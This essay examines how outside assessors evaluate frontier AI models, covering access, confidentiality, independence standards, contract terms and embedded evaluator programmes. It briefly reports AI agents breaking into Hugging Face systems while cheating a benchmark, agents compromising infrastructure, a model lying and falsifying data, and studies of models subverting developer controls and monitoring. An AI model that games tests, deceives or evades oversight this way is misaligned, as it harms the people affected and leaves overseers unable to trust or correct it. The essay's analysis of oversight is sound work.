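Developers worry most about leaks. A model's weights can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Milder forms of access also carry risks. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out the size of some of a model's internal layers, and a dishonest assessor could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Assessors who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Tlaie and Farrell's scenarios range from an API key accidentally posted online to state espionage. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, add the risk that an assessor's access outlasts the assessment.

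One technical safeguard is to let the assessor run her analysis on the developer's servers and receive only the results. She can study activations and gradients this way without holding a copy of the weights. The developer can also give her an account that expires, limit it to what the work requires, and log what she does. For sensitive documents, it can use a supervised reading room or "clean teams", a practice from company mergers in which the people who see confidential material stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Contracts can add non-disclosure terms and penalties.

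These measures protect weights better than they protect know-how. An assessor can't forget a training method she has read about, so the developer has to rely mainly on the contract to protect it.

Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site work the most secure arrangement, but think governments would resist letting foreign assessors into sensitive facilities. That objection is much weaker when the assessor and the developer are in the same country. Some assessors now work inside developers with nearly the same access as employees.

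Security measures take staff time, and some developers may lack people who know how to set them up. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each assessment and adopt common standards, so that they don't negotiate every arrangement from scratch. They offer less help with release schedules. Twenty business days is four weeks, during which the model may change and competitors may release their own models. A developer could reduce the delay by letting the assessor start on a checkpoint and rerun the most important tests on the final version.

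Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible, but they don't claim this for AL3, which they call experimental. Their view of AL2 seems right for log-probabilities and fine-tuning, since OpenAI has already offered both to outsiders.

### The mutual privacy problem

The assessor also has to keep some information secret. Her questions have to stay out of training data, and those about cyberattacks or weapons may themselves be dangerous. A developer that knows her scoring rule can improve the score without improving the property she wants to measure. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from details such as speed and steering-wheel position.

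They define the resulting conflict with sets. Let P₁ be the information the developer wants to keep private and P₂ the information the assessor wants to keep private. Let R₁ be what the developer needs to know from the assessor, and R₂ what the assessor needs to know from the developer. A privacy problem exists if P₁ ∩ R₂ is non-empty, meaning the assessor needs something the developer wants to keep private, or if P₂ ∩ R₁ is non-empty, meaning the developer needs something the assessor wants to keep private. If both are non-empty, the problem is mutual.

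Activations are a clear example of the first overlap. The second is less direct. A developer usually has no need to read the assessor's questions, but it may want proof that she is staying within the agreed limits, and the simplest way to get it is to watch what she sends. Some technical safeguards expose even more of her method. One proposed system for remote analysis would protect the model by requiring the developer to read and approve all of the assessor's code.

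To keep an assessor's tests confidential, developers usually promise zero data retention, which means they don't store the assessor's prompts or the model's answers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic uses this setting for outside evaluators, and OpenAI offers it on request where technically feasible. Google DeepMind and xAI say they neither log nor keep the data, although Google's assessors share some of it by agreement. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an assessor could verify such a promise. The creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and did not send their fully private set through the API.

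Zero data retention also makes it harder for the developer to notice an assessor misusing a helpful-only model, or someone using a stolen login, because the developer keeps no record of prompts. It could screen prompts automatically as they arrive and then delete them, but the assessor would still have to trust that it had done so.

A neutral intermediary could see both sides' information and tell each only what it needs to know, but developers would have to give up some control, and both parties would have to trust the intermediary. A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the machine's operator can't read, could in principle replace some of that trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK AISI have tried this with the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small, non-production systems. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration that could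 run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the assessor. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still far from practical for large language models.

Keeping an assessor's methods secret from the developer can weaken the assessment. After METR's predecessor at ARC tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the team find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give the assessor more access and information. The assessor might spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they think her independence may justify the extra time.

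### How much confidence the access can support

Charnock and colleagues' levels describe what an assessor receives. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusion. Many of the same limits apply to open-ended assessment.

At AAL-1, an auditor spends between a few weeks and a few months on one system. She can test several versions through an API and read reasoning traces and some internal documents, but she takes most of the company's statements on trust. She may conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. She can't rule out a capability that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal, or a system that the company never mentioned. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol looks roughly like an AAL-1 audit.

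An AAL-2 audit takes months and adds grey-box access, staff interviews, and records of safety decisions. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal tests and checks that the model on sale is the one she examined. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but she still assumes that her samples are representative and that the company isn't deceiving her.

An AAL-3 auditor would have white-box access to every model and the authority to examine any part of the company over several years, which should reveal most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to withstand a determined, well-funded attempt to cheat. Auditors would inspect hardware and make unannounced visits, and this level might be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

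In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and achievable immediately. It expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if there was investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. Its cost estimates are very uncertain: $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

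The projected date for AAL-2 has passed, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had obtained genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

The numbers on the two scales do not correspond. An assessor could have all the model access of AL2 and still fall short of AAL-2 because she interviewed nobody and never checked which model went on sale. The higher assurance levels also place conditions on the auditor; at AAL-3, for example, someone other than the audited company has to pay her.

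## What makes an external assessor independent

People use "independent" in at least four senses, not all of which concern who pays the assessor. An assessor can be independent in one sense without being independent in the others.

An assessor is methodologically independent if she is free to choose her tests. This is the only kind of independence that open-ended assessment guarantees by definition, and the Frontier Model Forum lists it among the benefits of external assessment. She is financially independent if she can do without the developer's money. She is organisationally independent if the developer does not own or govern her organisation, and if neither she nor her colleagues hold shares in the developer or are about to work there. She is editorially independent if she decides what goes into her published report.

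METR published its own account of its gpt-oss review but had little independence in its methods because OpenAI had set the terms. For its November 2026 report on the pace of AI research at Anthropic, METR took no payment and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. SecureBio sometimes takes money from developers but controls the conclusions of its reports.

Without methodological independence, an assessor may repeat the developer's mistakes. Money, personal ties and editorial control affect whether a bad result reaches the public. In the earlier example of a test that misses a dangerous capability 30% of the time, a clean report lowers a reader's estimate of the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to 23%. Suppose that pressure from the developer also turns half of the unfavourable results into clean reports. A model with the capability then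 gets a clean report 65% of the time, and the reader's estimate should fall only to 39%.

### The AEF-1 standard

On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The standard includes a checklist, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the network.

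SecureBio helped to write the standard and has published its own rules under five headings taken from it.

| Part of AEF-1 | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests snapshots as close as possible to the release version; requests versions without filters or safety training; discloses what it received and whether that was enough |
| Conflicts of interest | Asks some for-profit developers to cover its costs and takes nothing in other cases, and discloses which; refuses pay that depends on results; lets no developer control its work |
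| Analytic autonomy | Chooses the methods; controls the analysis, interpretation and wording of its own reports; shows them to the developer before publication |
| Methods and results | Reports the tests, harnesses, tools, settings and scores, the model versions and the testing window |
| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property; gives developers no authority to hide unfavourable findings; states whether redactions materially affect the conclusions |

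AEF-1 treats some conflicts of interest more strictly than others. Clause 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Clause 2.4 requires the assessor to disclose potential conflicts, including equity stakes (item 3) and anyone working on the evaluation while also working for the developer or a direct competitor (item 5). An assessor with such a conflict can apparently still meet clause 2.4 by disclosing it.

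Under its own rules, SecureBio publishes a separate report alongside the developer's, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind. The developer may ask it to remove confidential business information but not bad results. That distinction can be hard to apply, since a finding that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking could be both. Even then, the duty to state whether a redaction matters is useful because readers learn when something important is missing.

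### What AEF-1 leaves out

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the clauses on conflicts of interest have large gaps. The employment question covers only work done at the same time as the assessment, so an assessor can truthfully answer "no" if she left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

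Bak-Coleman reports that one of METR's assessors was in talks with Anthropic about a job while working on the November 2026 report, but METR still answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also describes a researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. That report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his former job.

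The ban on control covers only the developer whose model is under test. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, as one of its embedded evaluators. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but with even a small stake, a competitor of OpenAI could profit from Goodfire's success.

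Some of these gaps are smaller than they look, because the general duty in clause 2.4 covers any relevant conflict, whether or not the checklist asks about it, and METR itself disclosed the job talks that Bak-Coleman cites. But assessors in a hurry will answer only what the checklist asks. Adding questions about recent jobs and pending offers would take a few lines.

Many people with the right skills have worked at an AI developer, so excluding everyone with a recent tie would leave fewer qualified assessors. Bak-Coleman cites a more flexible rule from American heart-disease guidelines, which let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. A team assessing AI models could likewise let a former OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI's systems work, but leave the conclusions to colleagues.

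### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI's contracts give it considerable control over what outside assessors publish. On 19 November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with them. Under these terms, an assessor may use her work for research and academic publication only if the use is not commercial, it discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and she submits the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing.

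"Confidential information" includes OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and anything the assessor creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released that version or snapshot by the planned publication date. Results on the launch version therefore stop being confidential when OpenAI releases it. Results on an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version usually stay confidential because OpenAI rarely releases those versions, even though helpful-only results are often the most informative about misuse.

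Another excerpt makes all of the assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement confidential. An assessor bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what those terms were.

A third excerpt is more permissive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and does not cover non-commercial research on publicly available versions. This excerpt probably comes from a different kind of agreement, since it uses different names for the parties. Two years is still a long time to keep a safety finding confidential, because most users will have moved to newer models by then.

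In practice, OpenAI has approved several reports. METR and Irregular published reports on GPT-5 after OpenAI reviewed them, and Apollo did the same for o1. SecureBio's public report on GPT-5.6 Sol includes results from the helpful-only version, so OpenAI either approved them or had agreed to different terms. But readers can't tell from published reports how many others OpenAI delayed, changed or refused.

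OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its approval to those grounds or set a deadline for its reply. A developer with such terms could keep a report from influencing a release by replying late.

METR said in its GPT-5 report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text, which was not true of the other reports on METR's website. SecureBio's rule that developers may not hide unfavourable findings is hard to reconcile with an unlimited right of approval, unless SecureBio negotiated an exception.

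In September 2026, more than 100 people, including staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The conditions are meant for assessors who work inside developers, but they would suit other assessments too. They would let a developer redact information only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, personal privacy, security or public safety.

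### The case for letting developers review reports

Developers have good reasons to review some of what assessors publish. OpenAI argues that non-disclosure agreements allow it to share non-public information. Without them, assessors would probably receive less access. A developer can also catch factual mistakes, such as a result attributed to the wrong version of a model.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended redaction in more detail after METR's November 2026 report. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what had accelerated Anthropic's research would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about.

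The argument is convincing for training methods but much weaker for findings about how a model behaves, because learning that a model sometimes falsifies data does not help a competitor build a better one.

According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Their agreement partly offset this by letting METR reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's own conclusions depended on the missing material. METR was also free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but it warned that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the acceleration of AI R&D will continue.

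The less evidence a report contains, the more the assessor's other ties matter, because readers who can't check the data have to trust the people who collected it. One of METR's assessors, for example, was discussing a job with Anthropic, and a reader who has to take METR's word has good reason to care about that.

### Money, repeat access and staff

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors through direct payment, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. It promises that no payment depends on the results, but it can still choose a different assessor next time.

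Even if a developer reacts only slightly to criticism, an assessor can lose much of her future work. Suppose each assessment leads to another with probability p. The expected number of further assessments is p/(1 − p), which is nine if p is 90% and four if p is 80%. An assessor whose reputation for harsh reports lowers p from 90% to 80% therefore loses more than half of her expected future work. The calculation also applies to an assessor who charges nothing, because she still needs access to the next model.

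In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember behind two new laws on AI assessors, raised the problem that assessors sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between assessors and companies, with no uniform rules to correct it.

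METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying on donations and refusing payment for its evaluations. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that developers have given METR access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer stopped cooperating, METR would lose that support, though this would harm it less than losing a main customer would harm a company.

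Donations can create conflicts too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members to an ecosystem that grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have given a lot to AI safety. It also objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor who owns shares in a developer may prefer a reassuring report, while one who mainly worries about human extinction may be more willing to fund an organisation that finds alarming results.

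SecureBio charges some developers for its costs, which makes it more dependent on them than METR is, although it discloses each payment.

Joint research may compromise Apollo's independence more than fees do. Apollo helped OpenAI test its anti-scheming training and has assessed later OpenAI models for scheming. If OpenAI trained those models with the same method, Apollo was partly judging a safeguard it had helped to develop. Its unfavourable finding about GPT-5.5's lying suggests that it did not soften its assessment.

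Commercial firms may have other business with the companies they assess. Scale AI's main business, for example, was supplying training data to AI developers. In February 2025, its *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced that developers could have Scale test their models with methods it was designing with the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). Developers could choose whether to share the results with the government. Four months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. Scale could have remained as free to choose its methods as before, but few readers would have called it an independent assessor of Meta or of Meta's competitors.

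Staff also move between developers, assessors and funders. The chief executive of Guidelight, an organisation that works on AI standards, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme of a philanthropic fund. People who have worked for a developer make valuable assessors because they know where its tests are weak. But those who hope to return may hesitate to embarrass a future employer.

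### What happened when Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

The best experimental evidence on this kind of conflict comes from environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Certain factories had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator.

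The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in the control group continued to choose and pay their auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. They also ran back-checks, in which technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings soon afterwards. In the second year, they paid the assigned auditors partly according to accuracy.

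Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. If all the reported violations were real, 56% of the factories with a clean report (52 of every 93) were over the limit, so the regulator learned almost nothing from a clean report.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a violation as compliance. If that reduction applied evenly to the particulate readings, the share of clean reports that were wrong would fall from 56% to about 20%. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the worst polluters making most of the cuts. Their owners presumably expected the regulator to act on the more truthful reports.

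The trial shows that a conflict of interest can corrupt routine technical measurements, and that changing the incentives can largely correct them. The researchers introduced assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the trial can't show which change mattered most.

### How far the trial applies to AI

AI developers also choose their assessors and often pay them, which creates a similar conflict of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites evidence from financial auditing that also suggests such conflicts bias assessors. The bias among AI assessors is probably smaller than in Gujarat, because many are non-profits that publish under their own names, and some take no money from developers. No comparable trial with AI assessors seems to exist, so any estimate of the bias is a guess.

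Bias in an open-ended assessment would also be harder to detect. A pollution auditor who wants to please a factory has to write down a false number, and someone else can measure the same chimney again. An AI assessor could please a developer without falsifying anything, by choosing an easier test or stopping elicitation early. A back-check team could rerun a fifth of her tasks on the same model snapshot, rescore her transcripts, and might get the same results. To find what she had avoided, the team would need to devise its own tests, which amounts to a second assessment.

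The assessor also needs the developer's help in a way that a pollution auditor does not. Central payment would do little for her independence if the developer could still give troublesome assessors much less time than friendly ones. In Gujarat, more truthful reports reduced pollution because a regulator received them. Better reports on AI models may change less if the developer alone decides how to respond to them.

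### Pooled funds and assigned assessors

Koivula and Tlaie propose something close to the Gujarat arrangement. AI companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent non-profit would select assessors and pay them from it. Assessors would have to rotate away from a company after a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

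Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this contribution would be $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that its lowest level of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so $10 million would buy about 17 to 33 audits. Finding people to carry them out would be harder than paying for them. UK AISI reports from a meeting of the international measurement network that assessors are short of people and time as well as money.

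The shortage of qualified assessors weakens rotation most. If only two organisations can run a serious test of biological risk, they will simply alternate, and random assignment would send the same one back half the time. But the main benefit comes from taking the choice of assessor away from the developer, and that works even with a single qualified assessor. She has less reason to soften her report if the fund will send her again regardless of what she wrote last time.

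A fund would bring its own risks. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* argues that no assessor should depend on a single funder, which could happen if one fund paid for most of the field. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to convene the first members, so the industry would help set the rules. The fund would also keep a set of approved evaluation methods. They want these methods to evolve, but a narrow set would take away the freedom that makes an assessment open-ended. The fund could avoid this by approving people and security practices and leaving the tests to the assessor.

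### Disclosure and accreditation

Disclosure takes much less work. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the assessors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and type of access. A short standard form covering recent jobs, pending offers, payments, free tokens and the developer's rights over the text would fill most of these gaps. The conflicts would remain, and readers would still have to guess how much each one had affected the result.

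Accreditation would have an outside body check assessors' competence and independence. At a 2024 workshop, the researcher Deb Raji listed the lack of standardised certification and of protection against retaliation among the obstacles auditors faced, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024). The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on what the EU should demand of outside assessors. California has passed laws to set standards for assessors and create a registry.

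An accreditor could do what the AI Evaluator Forum can't credibly do alone, since the Forum's members helped write the standard they apply to themselves. But strict requirements would shrink an already small field. Requiring four years without any tie to a developer would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. A long track record requirement would favour the few established groups and keep out newcomers with different methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

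For now, a sensible accreditor would be strict about conflicts that an organisation can avoid without losing expertise, such as developer ownership, pay that depends on results, and contracts that let a developer block unfavourable findings. It could handle assessors' former employment at a developer through disclosure and recusal until more people have learned this work outside the large developers.

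## Evaluators who work inside the company

Most of the assessors described so far had access to a model for a few weeks and to whatever documents the developer chose to send. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with nearly the same access as an employee. She can watch a model during training, read internal records, question the people who built it and trace an incident back to its cause.

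Some behaviour is also much easier to see from inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI found that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran in the production ChatGPT setup. If agents did this in 5% of internal runs and 0.05% of product runs, an outsider who tested the product 200 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the behaviour.

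### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was a forerunner of embedded evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records. They investigated what the agents had done, what their goals were and how they had worked together, and published a report in August.

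OpenAI and the researchers had planned two days on site. Reuters reports that the work took six days over three visits, and that OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. If the researchers had stopped after two days, they would have drawn their conclusions from an incomplete record.

The three researchers had six days, which was far too little time to read everything. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The report is therefore probably more reliable on events that a person checked than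 on the record as a whole.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. After feedback from OpenAI, METR and Redwood also changed how the report was organised and worded and what it emphasised. Apart from the redactions, they said, the published version left out nothing that mattered to what they had concluded. They still endorsed their results and spoke well of the access OpenAI had given them by the end.

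The researchers also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. It gave them a reason to write a gentler report even if OpenAI never asked for one. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and a standard conflict-of-interest form would not have revealed this pressure.

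### Anthropic's three tiers

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which covers attacking Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

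Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, although it said when announcing this that pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet, would be better.

Accenture also has a large business interest in Anthropic's models. It is the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, even if Anthropic never pressured the evaluators.

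METR's arrangement followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic wants outsiders to see that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions publicly as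 long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR's study of how quickly Anthropic is speeding up its own research was separate from the embedded programme. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder quoted by ETV Bharat, said the study began well before the programme did.

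Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

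Starting a new evaluator on a small task is reasonable. Requiring approval to publish is harder to justify, because it discourages a harsh first report. Anthropic could block the report, and the evaluator might lose the chance to move up a tier. Anthropic could instead limit newcomers' access to sensitive material and still let them publish what they find.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, according to one person, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed.

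Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said the evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

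In these replies, the companies deny less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over new evaluators, and its lowest tier still includes those rights. OpenAI did not say how much it might redact, and a company that can remove anything it considers confidential may not need the right to reject a report.

The companies and evaluators discussed two other protections against leaks. One was to have employees of the developer observe the embedded teams, which could make other staff less willing to speak frankly. The other was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that rule applied to whole organisations, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI at once. If it applied to individuals, METR would need a separate team for each developer, and the field is already short of qualified people.

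Evaluators may also have to wait before they publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers also allow time for a fix when they find a flaw that attackers could use. A delay is harder to defend when the finding is that a model deceives its users, because publishing it does little to help attackers and would warn those users.

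### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni said he had worked on the investigation too.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni similarly said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking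 too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it added that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

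The two sides partly agree about METR. Wall Street Journal sources quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* said that OpenAI had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went further. So contact with evaluators was apparently part of the reason for the firings, but it is unclear whether the researchers broke a rule or OpenAI used the contact as a pretext. Outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI has not published its evidence.

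The dismissals could make embedded evaluation harder even if they were justified. An employee who doesn't know what the three people dismissed did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the easiest response is to say as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell evaluators.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods and publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors will receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

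The four projects vary in how open-ended they are. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or their developer's controls. The team will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and ask whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. The team will have about 500 working days in total, compared with the 18 in the Hugging Face investigation.

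Transluce will mainly review OpenAI's existing alignment evaluations, a form of confirmation, although it can also run some of its own tests. Goodfire's work is closer to supplementation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its own researchers are the primary audience for Goodfire's findings, and he compares the project to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

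Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the six-week pilot in unusual detail. The pilot begins in early December. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It expects a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

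Transluce's staff will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they will not be allowed to publish results about it. The public will therefore learn nothing directly from this access, which is part of what makes embedding valuable. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full findings and will be a safeguard if it is willing to act on them.

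Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule may prevent mistakes, since an employee can misremember or speak too broadly, but OpenAI can also refuse to confirm something true and embarrassing. Apollo may disclose the refusal, and remarks it can't publish may still help it decide what to investigate.

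Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the assessors really seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

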